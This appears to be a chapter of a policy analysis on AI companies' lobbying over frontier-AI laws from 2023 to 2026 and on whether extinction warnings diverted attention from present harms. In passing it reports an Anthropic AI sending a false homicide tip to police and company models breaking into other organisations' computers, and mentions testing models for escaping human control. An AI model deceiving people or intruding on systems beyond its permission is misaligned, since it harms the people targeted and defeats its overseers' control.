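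In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy researcher Dean Ball thought fixed thresholds would eventually reach companies unable to comply. Like the Carnegie Endowment, he preferred to regulate the large developers as companies. Another option is a threshold that moves with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning estimated that a rule covering models within a factor of ten of the largest would capture a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. That would spare companies well behind the leaders, but it would also exempt them just as they became able to build the models that had worried legislators a few years earlier.

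## What the AI companies lobbied for

A company with billions of dollars in revenue can afford to support a law that costs it a few million, whatever its reasons. Its requests to add or remove particular duties are better evidence of what it wants than its support for the law.

### What each explanation predicts

If the leading companies were attempting classical capture, they would likely have pressed for strict, binding rules and resisted exemptions for smaller developers, because rules only keep out competitors that can't afford to comply. Under corrosive capture, they would likely have praised regulation in general but objected to each bill, offering voluntary promises or a future federal law instead. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed were more worried about the weak rules that corrosive capture produces.

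Some executives may mean what they say about the dangers. If so, they should accept rules that delay their own company's work or cost it money, even when competitors refuse, and ask for the same things in private as in public.

The same lobbying position can have different motives. A company that endorses a bill requiring published safety plans may hope that rivals will struggle with the paperwork, that a mild law will head off a stricter one, or that publication will make AI safer. A call for federal legislation is also ambiguous, since the new law could be stronger than the state laws it replaced or require almost nothing. Opposition to a bill proves little by itself either, because someone who fears a catastrophe can still think the bill is badly written.

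### Lobbying in Europe

In June 2023, a month after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, *Time* published details of OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels. The company had argued in a September 2022 paper that the EU should not treat a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 as high-risk just because somebody might use it for a high-risk purpose. Altman also said in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, but he said within days that the company had no plans to leave.

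OpenAI wrote the paper eight months before Altman's testimony, so it was not asking for opposite things at the same time. The paper was also about a product already on sale, which the licence Altman proposed would have exempted too.

The French developer Mistral went further and wanted the EU to regulate applications of AI instead of the underlying models. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, was one of its advisers. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that model developers should follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. The final AI Act did regulate the models. Mistral was a newcomer, so its campaign fits the theory that regulation hurts challengers, but any company might resist a new cost.

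The companies split over the EU's code of practice in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it, while Meta refused, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Signing is weak evidence of enthusiasm for the rules, because the companies had to comply with the Act anyway and the code offered a convenient way to do so.

### The fight over SB 1047

The California bill of 2024 is a better test because it would have banned unreasonably dangerous releases. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI argued that Congress should regulate frontier AI, and that a state law would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Meta objected that developers of open models would be responsible for what other people did with those models. Elon Musk, who ran the AI company xAI, supported the bill.

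This opposition is hard to explain as classical capture. The companies publicly complained that the bill demanded too much, not that it exempted too many small developers. Defenders of the capture theory could argue that the bill would have imposed new liability on the leading companies without protecting them from smaller competitors, which it exempted, although Altman's licensing proposal had also exempted smaller developers.

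Anthropic took a middle position. In July 2024 it asked legislators to drop the bill's planned state agency and the penalties that could apply before any harm had occurred. After legislators made many of the changes it wanted, Anthropic told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it said it was not certain.

Amodei described these negotiations in a long post on X in early December 2026. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) published a full translation in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). Amodei wrote that the large companies hated SB 1047 far more than ordinary legislation, and that a veto was almost certain unless at least one of them became neutral. He spent several weeks reading the bill, drafting alternatives, and talking to the other companies about their objections. He thought Anthropic had almost persuaded them to soften their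 opposition, but they still found the amended version too strict.

According to Amodei, an investor made threats to pressure Anthropic into opposing the bill outright, while safety advocates attacked the company for weakening it. He also phoned Newsom to repeat Anthropic's cautious support. If his account is accurate, Anthropic accepted some political risk for a bill that would have regulated it. But it had also asked for weaker enforcement, and outsiders can't tell whether it asked only for what was needed to win votes.

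Amodei also read economic theory about regulatory capture while working on the bill. He concluded that capture was real in some industries but that the way critics applied the idea to AI made almost no sense. He was not neutral on the question, and he gave no detailed argument for his conclusion in the post.

### State laws and preemption

The companies' positions moved further apart in 2025. In March, OpenAI asked the White House to exempt AI developers from state laws and offered a voluntary partnership with the federal government in return. Google also asked for federal preemption. When Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, the *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were supporting it. Amodei opposed it in the *New York Times* and proposed a federal transparency standard.

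Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 that September. In August, OpenAI had asked Newsom to let companies comply by following the EU code or making an agreement with federal testers. This would have spared OpenAI duplicate work but also replaced some of the state's requirements with commitments OpenAI had already accepted.

In his December post, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had produced a stronger draft, which became one of the sources for SB 53, and that the bill's author had to compromise until at least one other large AI company, which Amodei did not name, was neutral or better. If he is right, industry opposition weakened the law. Whether that was capture depends on how much safety the missing provisions would have added.

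In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei lists New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws that Anthropic helped to pass. But in June 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark criticised an early draft of the RAISE Act as too broad. Both Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the law when Governor Hochul signed it that December, after she and legislators had agreed to weaken it.

Federal lobbying against state AI laws continued in 2026. Shaw (2026) reported in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that a dozen congressional aides flew to Austin, Texas, at the industry's expense. They met executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and other companies that wanted Congress to override state AI rules. Some of the aides worked for co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI task force. The trip gave the companies access to people who draft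 legislation, but it is not evidence that any aide changed a bill afterwards.

### Rival political funds

The dispute over state laws also drew campaign money. Leading the Future, a political fund launched in August 2025, announced more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers included Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who contributed as an individual. The fund supported one national framework in place of many state laws. An early target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

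Meta started its own funds to influence state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who support AI safeguards. Amodei later confirmed that Anthropic had paid for opposition to Leading the Future.

These alliances fit poorly with the 2023 accusation that leading AI companies would use regulation to shut out startups. Marc Andreessen had made that accusation, yet two years later his firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were financing the same campaign against state regulation. Brockman may have sincerely preferred federal rules, but there were none to replace the state laws, so in the short term the campaign would have left OpenAI less regulated.

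Anthropic's donation fits the other explanations better, since the company was paying to elect people who might impose costs on it. Spending $20 million would be a strange way to obtain weak regulation when a much richer fund was already campaigning for it, though Anthropic may have been buying influence over rules it expected anyway.

### The change of direction in 2026

In mid-2026 Amodei said that transparency was no longer enough. He had previously worried that laws written before the risks were clear would create pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers. He now thought the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had made the risks clear, and he wanted AI regulated much as aircraft are. Under his proposal, outside experts would test each model above a compute threshold for its ability to carry out cyberattacks, help make biological weapons, escape human control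 or speed up AI research in ways that made the other dangers worse. The government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable.

In 2023, Altman asked for licences that the government could revoke, and Microsoft's plan would have required a licence before deployment. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic was the first large AI company to support testing backed by a real power to block models, but this is true only of the recent debate.

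In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked companies to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and asked democratic governments to work with industry on the speed of development. He also wanted the United States to seek an agreement with China while keeping its export controls. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed the essay within nine hours. Hassabis approved of the direction but thought the details needed work.

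Berkowitz suggested that publicly promising to put safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid harsh regulation designed by others. Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, wanted to outlaw the most advanced AI. If fear of a ban was the main motive, the companies would be expected to have preferred mild rules they had helped write. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, added that Anthropic was leading the AI race when it called for a slowdown, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that applied to all companies equally could therefore have preserved its lead.

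Executives could also ask for strict rules that month without expecting to obey them soon, because the government was unlikely to pass any. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that President Trump dismissed the efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy" and that the Speaker of the House largely deferred to him.

### A voluntary accord and five different plans

On 29 September AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement to police themselves. It recommended measures similar to Amodei's outside evaluators. VandeHei and Allen (2026) observed in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* that this left the public trusting enormous companies to supervise themselves and perhaps one another. A few weeks later Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police. The White House then told companies that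 reporting security incidents and repairing the harm were "not optional", although the president had just approved a voluntary system.

The accord fits corrosive capture if the companies wanted it to replace legislation. Their other proposals show that they did not all want the same thing. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the public plans of five developers. Anthropic wanted an agency that could block dangerous releases and gave the most detail about keeping evaluators independent, including assigning them to companies at random.

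OpenAI wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to become the government's main testing body, but its policy agenda did not address whether the centre should be able to stop a release. OpenAI had asked for relief from state AI laws in 2025, but it had since become friendlier to them and treated them as steps towards a national standard. It thought every such law should require a safety framework, incident reports and independent audits.

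Google proposed a new body that the industry would fund and the government would supervise. Before releasing a significantly more capable model, a company would certify to this body that it had met the requirements. Annual audits would at first check mainly whether the company had followed its own procedures, so a developer with undemanding procedures could pass easily. Government supervision would make the scheme stronger than a voluntary promise, but the companies would be funding the body that oversaw them.

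Meta rejected review before release. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that the United States could lose its lead if releases were delayed by even a month. He offered instead to give the government models that were still in training, and staff to help examine them. Officials could learn about a danger early, but they would have no power to act on it. His plan did not mention outside audits.

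Microsoft's 2023 plan remained the closest to Altman's original proposal. It would require licences for deploying powerful models and for the data centres used to train them. Microsoft owns many data centres, and smaller owners might find a licence harder to obtain, so this proposal fits classical capture better than most. Pielemeier and colleagues do not report whether Microsoft was still lobbying for it.

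### The November proposals

On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) expanded the ideas in his September essay into principles for legislation, including a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) quotes his reason for wanting a statute: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

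Other companies made statements the same day. Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence, and for companies to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. Hassabis backed the British prime minister's call for a global agreement to keep humans in control. As VandeHei and Allen describe the statements, Amodei's list was closer to a bill than either of them.

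Asking for a law had become somewhat riskier by then, because one was more likely to pass. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January and that their leaders want legislation, although the White House may resist. Amodei asked for more after the election than before it, whereas a company that praised regulation only because it expected none to pass would be expected to become more cautious.

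In September Sacks had dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, writing that otherwise "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Anthropic partly met the challenge by postponing some releases and delaying the training of its next model by six weeks. It also began waiting 14 days before using a new model to help develop the next, as Parekh (2026) explains in *AI*. These steps put Anthropic at a disadvantage because rivals could carry on working, but 14 days is less than a quarter of the shortest pause that Amodei wanted Congress to impose on everyone, which was 60 days.

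Parekh describes Amodei's proposed federal rules as "a federal floor, not a ceiling", meaning that states could still pass stricter laws. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic. One reason for the distrust was a document leaked six weeks earlier.

### Anthropic's leaked draft bill

On 16 October *Politico* published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson calling its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", a description safety advocates disputed. The draft is especially useful evidence because Anthropic had not written it for the public and had published a proposal of its own a few months before.

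| Subject | Anthropic's public position, 2026 | Leaked draft | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a model | The government can block or reverse a release | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal court | The commerce secretary can suspend a model, and the company can then contest it |
| Dangers that justify stopping it | Unacceptable risk from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control or automated AI research | Imminent risk from the first three, above a fixed level of harm | An "imminent catastrophic risk" |
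| Outside evaluators | A government agency, or private bodies it authorises and inspects | Private bodies that register and certify themselves | Licensed private bodies for very large developers |
| State laws | Override them only with an equally strong or stronger federal law | Override those on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports | Override them in the areas it covers |

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft bill set the level of harm at more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. No other agency could have suspended a model. Developers could have paid their evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have had 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department.

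Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. He thought Anthropic's business interests had prevailed. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, warned that without licences, evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Gomez described a similar problem in the market for credit ratings.

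Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, answered the critics a few days later in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said the draft translated Anthropic's public framework into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out some newer ideas. He agreed to revise the section on state laws so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model.

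Cimino defended the role of the courts. He wanted judges to act quickly in an emergency, as they can in cases of workplace or chemical danger, while protecting companies from abuse of a substantial power. He acknowledged that the standard of proof must not be so high that officials never use the power. He added that the harm thresholds came from California law, though it was probably time to reconsider them.

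The draft copied its numbers from California's SB 53, which uses them to define the catastrophic risks that a developer must assess and disclose. The draft instead used them to decide when the government could intervene, so a cyberattack expected to cause $900 million in damage and no injuries would have been too small to justify blocking a model.

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thought officials should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards, because some AI accidents might be irreversible. He pointed out that even under the workplace-safety law, a court can issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer. He also noted that an evaluator chosen by the developer might be the government's only source of information inside the company. He took the risk of political abuse seriously, but thought the draft looked like a choice to put business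 interests first.

Amodei later defended the courts by arguing that a procedure can sound lenient but turn out strict. In his view, an agency with unlimited discretion may approve models carelessly, while one that has to justify itself to a judge must investigate properly. His argument has some merit, but Carpenter and Ezell had worried that such officials would be too slow, not too lenient. It also doesn't answer Mowshowitz's point about speed, because a rigorous decision is of limited use if the model stays available while the court considers it.

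Amodei admitted that Anthropic should not have made the text look like a complete bill, and that the text overrode state laws too broadly. He accepted responsibility, although he had not read the draft. He described it as a small part of a long process, unlike SB 1047, on which he had spent weeks. His account makes deliberate deception less likely, but congressional offices could still have used the text, and Anthropic promised changes only after outsiders had read it.

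### Judging the predictions

The table compares the largest American developers. A dash does not mean that a company was neutral.

| Company | SB 1047 | EU code | State transparency laws | Federal limits on state laws | Power to block releases in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sought changes, then cautious support | Signed | Supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 | Opposed the 2025 moratorium, but its leaked draft overrode some laws | Supported, with a court deciding in the leaked draft |
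| OpenAI | Opposed | Signed | Sought alternatives to SB 53's requirements, welcomed the RAISE Act | Sought them in 2025, friendlier to state laws in 2026 | Not addressed in its policy agenda |
| Google | Opposed | Signed | – | Sought them in 2025 | Preferred self-certification |
| Meta | Opposed | Refused | – | Reported lobbying for the 2025 moratorium | Rejected review before release |
| Microsoft | – | Signed | – | Reported lobbying for the 2025 moratorium | Proposed licences in 2023 |

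Classical capture explains little of this lobbying before 2026. OpenAI asked for licensing in 2023, but it then opposed a strict bill that covered only expensive models, and in 2025 it asked for relief from state laws. It may have wanted a barrier to rivals and stopped asking once licensing looked unlikely, but that would not explain why it opposed other rules that would also have burdened competitors of its own size.

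The retreat of 2025 fits corrosive capture much better, particularly at OpenAI and Google, which supported regulation in principle while trying to limit or replace state laws. It is evidence against the idea that all the leading companies were sincerely willing to accept costly rules. A sincere executive might have thought a national standard safer than a patchwork of state laws, but would have had reason to keep those laws until Congress passed a national standard. Meta fits less well because it openly opposed many of the rules that a company engaged in corrosive capture would be expected to undermine quietly.

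The change in 2026 partly revives the classical explanation. The leading companies were asking for a coordinated slowdown and an antitrust exemption, and Anthropic was the only one of the biggest companies that had declined to sign the July letter supporting open-weight models. But Anthropic's leaked draft would have done little to keep out competitors. Evaluators that could certify themselves would probably have been cheap, and a startup would have been safer from sudden suspension than under the FRONTIER Act.

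Corrosive capture predicts those same features, namely a public call for the power to block models, followed by private text that made the power difficult to use. The explanation that the companies were sincerely concerned also gained support in 2026, because they had new reasons to be afraid after their own models broke into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's donation, its delays and its record on state laws are hard to explain as mere advertising. Most plausibly, Anthropic wanted more regulation than its competitors did, and also wanted to limit how officials could use it. It is too early to tell whether OpenAI and Google will stand by their new statements when an actual bill is negotiated.

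### What private records would add

Amodei wrote that most of Anthropic's work on legislation happened in private, and the same is probably true of its competitors. American companies must report how much they spend on federal lobbying and which bills they discuss, but not whether they wanted a bill passed, weakened or defeated. Campaign finance reports identify the donors to a political fund, although some non-profit groups can keep their donors secret. Congress is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, so a journalist cannot use it to obtain a company's suggested amendments from a senator's office.

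The most useful records would be successive versions of the same bill with each company's requested changes. They could show which company had to become neutral before SB 53 could pass, and what it received in return. They would also show whether anyone asked legislators to include smaller developers. Such a request would be much stronger evidence of classical capture than any speech. Anthropic could release the stronger draft of SB 53 that Amodei says it wrote, so readers could check which protections it had wanted and which others removed.

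## Whether present harms lost attention

SB 53 and most of the other bills that AI companies fought over dealt with catastrophic risks. Critics of the extinction warnings had feared something like this in 2023, when they predicted that AI's existing harms would lose public concern, funding and legislators' time. Losing one of these doesn't prove that the others were lost. Voters can keep worrying about biased hiring software while their legislature spends a year on biological weapons, and a foundation can give more to AI ethics groups while a regulator drops the subject.

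### Public opinion

The best experimental evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), by two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, a website for paid survey participants, and ran three experiments in 2024, each with different participants. The first, in February, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

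One group in each experiment read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present dangers such as discrimination and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone. Across the three experiments, Hoes and Gilardi asked people how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant it would be.

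The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 points in June. The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of present harms. A P value is roughly the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its P value is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the values upwards because anyone who runs many tests will get some low values by chance.

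| Question about present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is AI capable of causing them? | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Is AI capable of causing them? | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Is AI capable of causing them? | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| How likely are they? | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| How likely are they? | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
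| How significant would they be? | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| How significant would they be? | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only the increase in February is significant. The fall of 0.42 in May narrowly misses significance and is the only result that would support the critics. Hoes and Gilardi ran the larger June experiment partly to check the earlier ones, and found a small rise on the same question. They conclude there is no consistent evidence of distraction, which is more cautious than their title. Participants also thought present harms were more likely than catastrophes, even after reading about extinction.

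Participants rated each kind of risk separately, so they could give both ten out of ten, whereas a committee, an editor or a foundation has to choose between them. In the February and May experiments, participants also ranked risks, which is closer to a real choice, but the published article concentrates on the ratings.

The experiments also tested only a brief exposure, on people who had probably seen many such warnings in the previous year, so they can't show what a year of headlines does to the public, let alone what private briefings do to a senator's staff. A later review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), accordingly treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not as settling what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Hoes herself made the modest claim, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks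 More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

### What officials and researchers discussed

Late in 2023 an AI governance researcher, who admitted to being closer to the people worried about extreme risks, gathered several indicators of public attention. Google searches for "algorithmic bias", "AI ethics" and most of the well-known critics and their organisations were higher after that spring's extinction warnings than in the months before. Several critics also gained Twitter followers faster than before.

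Interest in AI was growing generally, so the researcher tried to separate the effect of extinction warnings from that growth. Most of the estimated effects were too small to distinguish from zero. When interest in extinction rose, searches for copyright fell somewhat and searches for AI ethics fell slightly, while searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, increased. The researcher assumed that only general interest in AI affected both searches about extinction and searches about present harms, but conceded that this was unrealistic.

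The policy indicators were mixed. President Biden's executive order dealt with discrimination, fraud and privacy as well as frontier models, and members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and privacy in the months after the extinction statement. At the Bletchley summit, however, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to extreme risks, and only one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers explained that other international bodies and national governments were already handling those subjects. These indicators cover less than a year, which is too short to show what happens to legislation.

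*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyses the six US Senate "Oversight of AI" hearings that Senator Blumenthal's subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, beginning with the one at which Altman proposed licensing AI. Leach agrees with the critics that present harms got too little consideration, but blames other beliefs: that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop it, and that America had to stay ahead of China. Altman said, for instance, that AI might one day help to cure cancer and deal with climate change, but that current systems could not. Blumenthal later listed both among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification.

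The belief that AI was unstoppable also worked against people who feared extinction. Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the letter calling for a pause, testified at the July 2023 hearing. Blumenthal told them he did not think a pause would happen, and compared AI development to a gold rush. Russell himself estimated the value of human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more, which is unlikely to have encouraged the senators to slow its development.

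Leach identified these themes by reading the testimony and did not measure how much time the senators spent on extinction, so the analysis can't show which idea drew the most attention away from present harms. Leach also overstates the companies' presence by counting ten of sixteen participants as industry representatives. The paper lists 21 witnesses and describes only eight solely as "tech industry". The subjects of the hearings are also evidence against a simple story of distraction. One hearing in 2024 was about journalism and another was about election deepfakes, and Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, testified at the last hearing.

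*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears about AI exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. But the near-term security risks the Lords had in mind were cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation, so this change of priorities would have done little for job applicants rejected by a biased algorithm.

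Researchers also kept studying discrimination. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025. Discrimination and hate speech was one of the two most common safety topics throughout, along with false or misleading information. Malicious uses, which include biological weapons and cyberattacks, came third. AI companies' technical reports also covered discrimination from the beginning, though they focused more on weapons and cyberattacks in the last two years of the period.

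Chalkidis and Søgaard found that researchers had neglected addiction to chatbots and the loss of skills through relying on them. Only ten of about 18,000 papers in 2025 dealt with threats to mental health or thinking. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several reasons, including that such harms are hard to measure, that companies want people to keep using their products, and that academics tend to follow the industry's interests. They do not list attention to extinction risk as a reason. But they did not chart research on AI escaping human control, so their figures can't be used to compare its growth with that of research on bias.

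### Counting the laws

Three American states had passed frontier AI laws by December 2026. Laws on present harms are much more common. Nearly every state has legislated against some kind of deepfake, such as fake sexual images or fake recordings of candidates, and all three states with frontier laws have also regulated everyday uses of AI. Two weeks after signing SB 53, California's Governor Newsom signed a law requiring operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York has a similar requirement. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 prohibits employers from using AI in ways that discriminate.

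By a simple count of federal laws, present harms have received more attention than frontier risks. Congress has passed no law on frontier AI, but it passed the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images, and requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request.

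A simple count of laws gives a ban on one type of fake picture the same weight as a law on every hiring decision in a state. Deepfake laws are also relatively easy to pass, because the victims are sympathetic and few companies want to defend the pictures. Rules against discrimination impose costs on employers, banks and software companies, and rules on surveillance restrict the police. Many of the critics in 2023 cared most about discrimination and surveillance, and progress on both has been slower.

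A Colorado law on AI in health care took effect in August 2026 (Wilson, 2026, *Dozens of New Colorado Laws Went Into Effect Yesterday*). But in the same session, legislators shelved all three bills that would have restricted police access to data that could identify people, including one on location records from automatic licence-plate readers (Colorado General Assembly, *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*). Illinois has had trouble putting its employment law into practice. In June the state postponed a public hearing on when employers must tell people about their use of AI, and set no new date (Faegre Drinker, 2026).

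Officials can also act without a new AI law. On 1 June, Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Altman under the state's existing law on deceptive business practices. The attorney general claims that ChatGPT encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves, helped mass shooters, addicted children and weakened users' critical thinking. No court has yet decided whether these claims are true. The claims about addiction and critical thinking concern harms that Chalkidis and Søgaard found researchers neglecting.

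### Rules that governments cut back

The critics' best evidence is a series of decisions in 2025 and 2026 to weaken or delay protection against present harms. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It wanted the institute to work on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

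Fear of extreme risks had helped to create the institute, and when ministers narrowed its work, they kept the part on those risks and dropped the part on bias. This is close to what the critics had predicted. But that fear explains what ministers kept better than it explains why they cut anything, because they also had other reasons to narrow the institute's work. They wanted AI to produce economic growth, and they announced a partnership with Anthropic on the same day as the change. A few days earlier, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. The government also postponed a bill it had promised in 2024 on the most powerful models, so frontier regulation suffered too.

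The European Union's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring software, were due to take effect in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, and the EU has since postponed them. The duties on developers of general-purpose models went ahead on schedule, so in this case frontier rules did advance while protections against discrimination were delayed.

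The Commission said this was because the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. Outside standards bodies, not the officials who supervise frontier models, were late in producing them. Companies and several governments had also complained that the AI Act would make Europe less competitive, an argument unrelated to extinction. Some protections against present harms had already taken effect, including bans in February 2025 on social scoring and on most software that claims to detect employees' emotions. The same month, the Commission announced it was dropping a proposed law to make it easier to sue over damage caused by AI, which could have helped victims of either kind of harm.

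The best-documented case is Colorado's SB 205, a 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions about people. Governor Jared Polis signed it but complained of a "complex compliance regime", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). According to McDonald Hopkins' *Colorado AI Act* (2026), technology companies and other businesses then called the law too cumbersome, a special session in 2025 failed to produce a compromise, and legislators postponed the law until June 2026.

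Trump's executive order of December 2025 then singled out SB 205 as "excessive State regulation" (Holland & Knight, 2026). In April 2026 Musk's company xAI sued to overturn the law, arguing that it violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and the Justice Department supported the suit. On 27 April a federal magistrate judge blocked the state from enforcing SB 205 (McDermott, *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*, 2026). Four days later legislators introduced a replacement, SB 189, and Polis signed it on 14 May.

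Colorado's new law takes effect in January 2027. It still covers software that scores, ranks or classifies people for important decisions, but relies mainly on telling those people about its use. Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) reports that the rewrite leaves out the earlier law's bias audits. A news report published by ArcaMax says progressive groups and labour organisations helped negotiate the text alongside technology companies. It quotes a legislator named Rodriguez calling it a bill "that nobody's happy with, but everyone can live with".

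None of these accounts mentions extinction as a reason for the change. Colorado had no frontier law to replace SB 205, and the pressure came from businesses, the governor, a lawsuit and the White House. The privacy group EPIC reports in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that Polis had even supported the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.

Musk's record is awkward for both sides of the argument. He had signed the letter calling for a pause and supported California's SB 1047, yet his company, xAI, challenged a Colorado law on discrimination in court. Despite Brauner and Chan's hopes for shared remedies, this shows that someone who fears extinction may still oppose rules on present harms. But xAI did not argue that Colorado should focus on extinction risk instead.

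If extinction warnings had diverted legislators from present harms, frontier rules should have advanced while rules on present harms stalled. In the United States, both kinds of rules suffered setbacks. Trump revoked Biden's reporting duty, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and New York removed its ban on unreasonably dangerous releases. The moratorium would have overridden state laws of both kinds. Lennett (2025) wrote in *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the political fund Leading the Future also opposed state AI regulation in general. Hostility to regulation and pressure from companies explain these setbacks more simply than distraction does.

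The extinction warnings may still have had a smaller effect. Without them, more advocates might have spent 2025 defending SB 205, though there is no way to check. The risk of distraction may also have grown since the AI break-ins of summer 2026, because the federal bills that followed mostly concern frontier models. Congress will also have to make time to address AI discrimination, and it has so far shown little sign of doing so.

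### Where the money went

Funding for the best-known critics did not collapse after the extinction statement. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR, Gebru's institute, $1 million for three years in 2021 and $1.1 million for two years in August 2023, an increase from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. Ford's support for the Algorithmic Justice League rose from $570,000 over five years to $1.33 million over three, or from $114,000 to about $443,000 a year. The MacArthur Foundation also made new grants to such groups in 2023.

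On 1 November 2023, the first day of the Bletchley summit, ten American philanthropies announced that they would spend more than $200 million to address AI's effects on the public, emphasizing present harms, but gave no timetable. Open Philanthropy's earlier grants to CSET totaled less than half that amount, and much of CSET's work was on national security rather than extinction.

The British government put more public money into frontier AI. In April 2023 it set aside an initial £100 million for the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute, about three times the £31 million it announced in June for a university consortium on responsible AI. But ministers announced the taskforce's funding a month before the extinction statement. Both sums were also new, so the consortium did not lose an existing budget to the taskforce.

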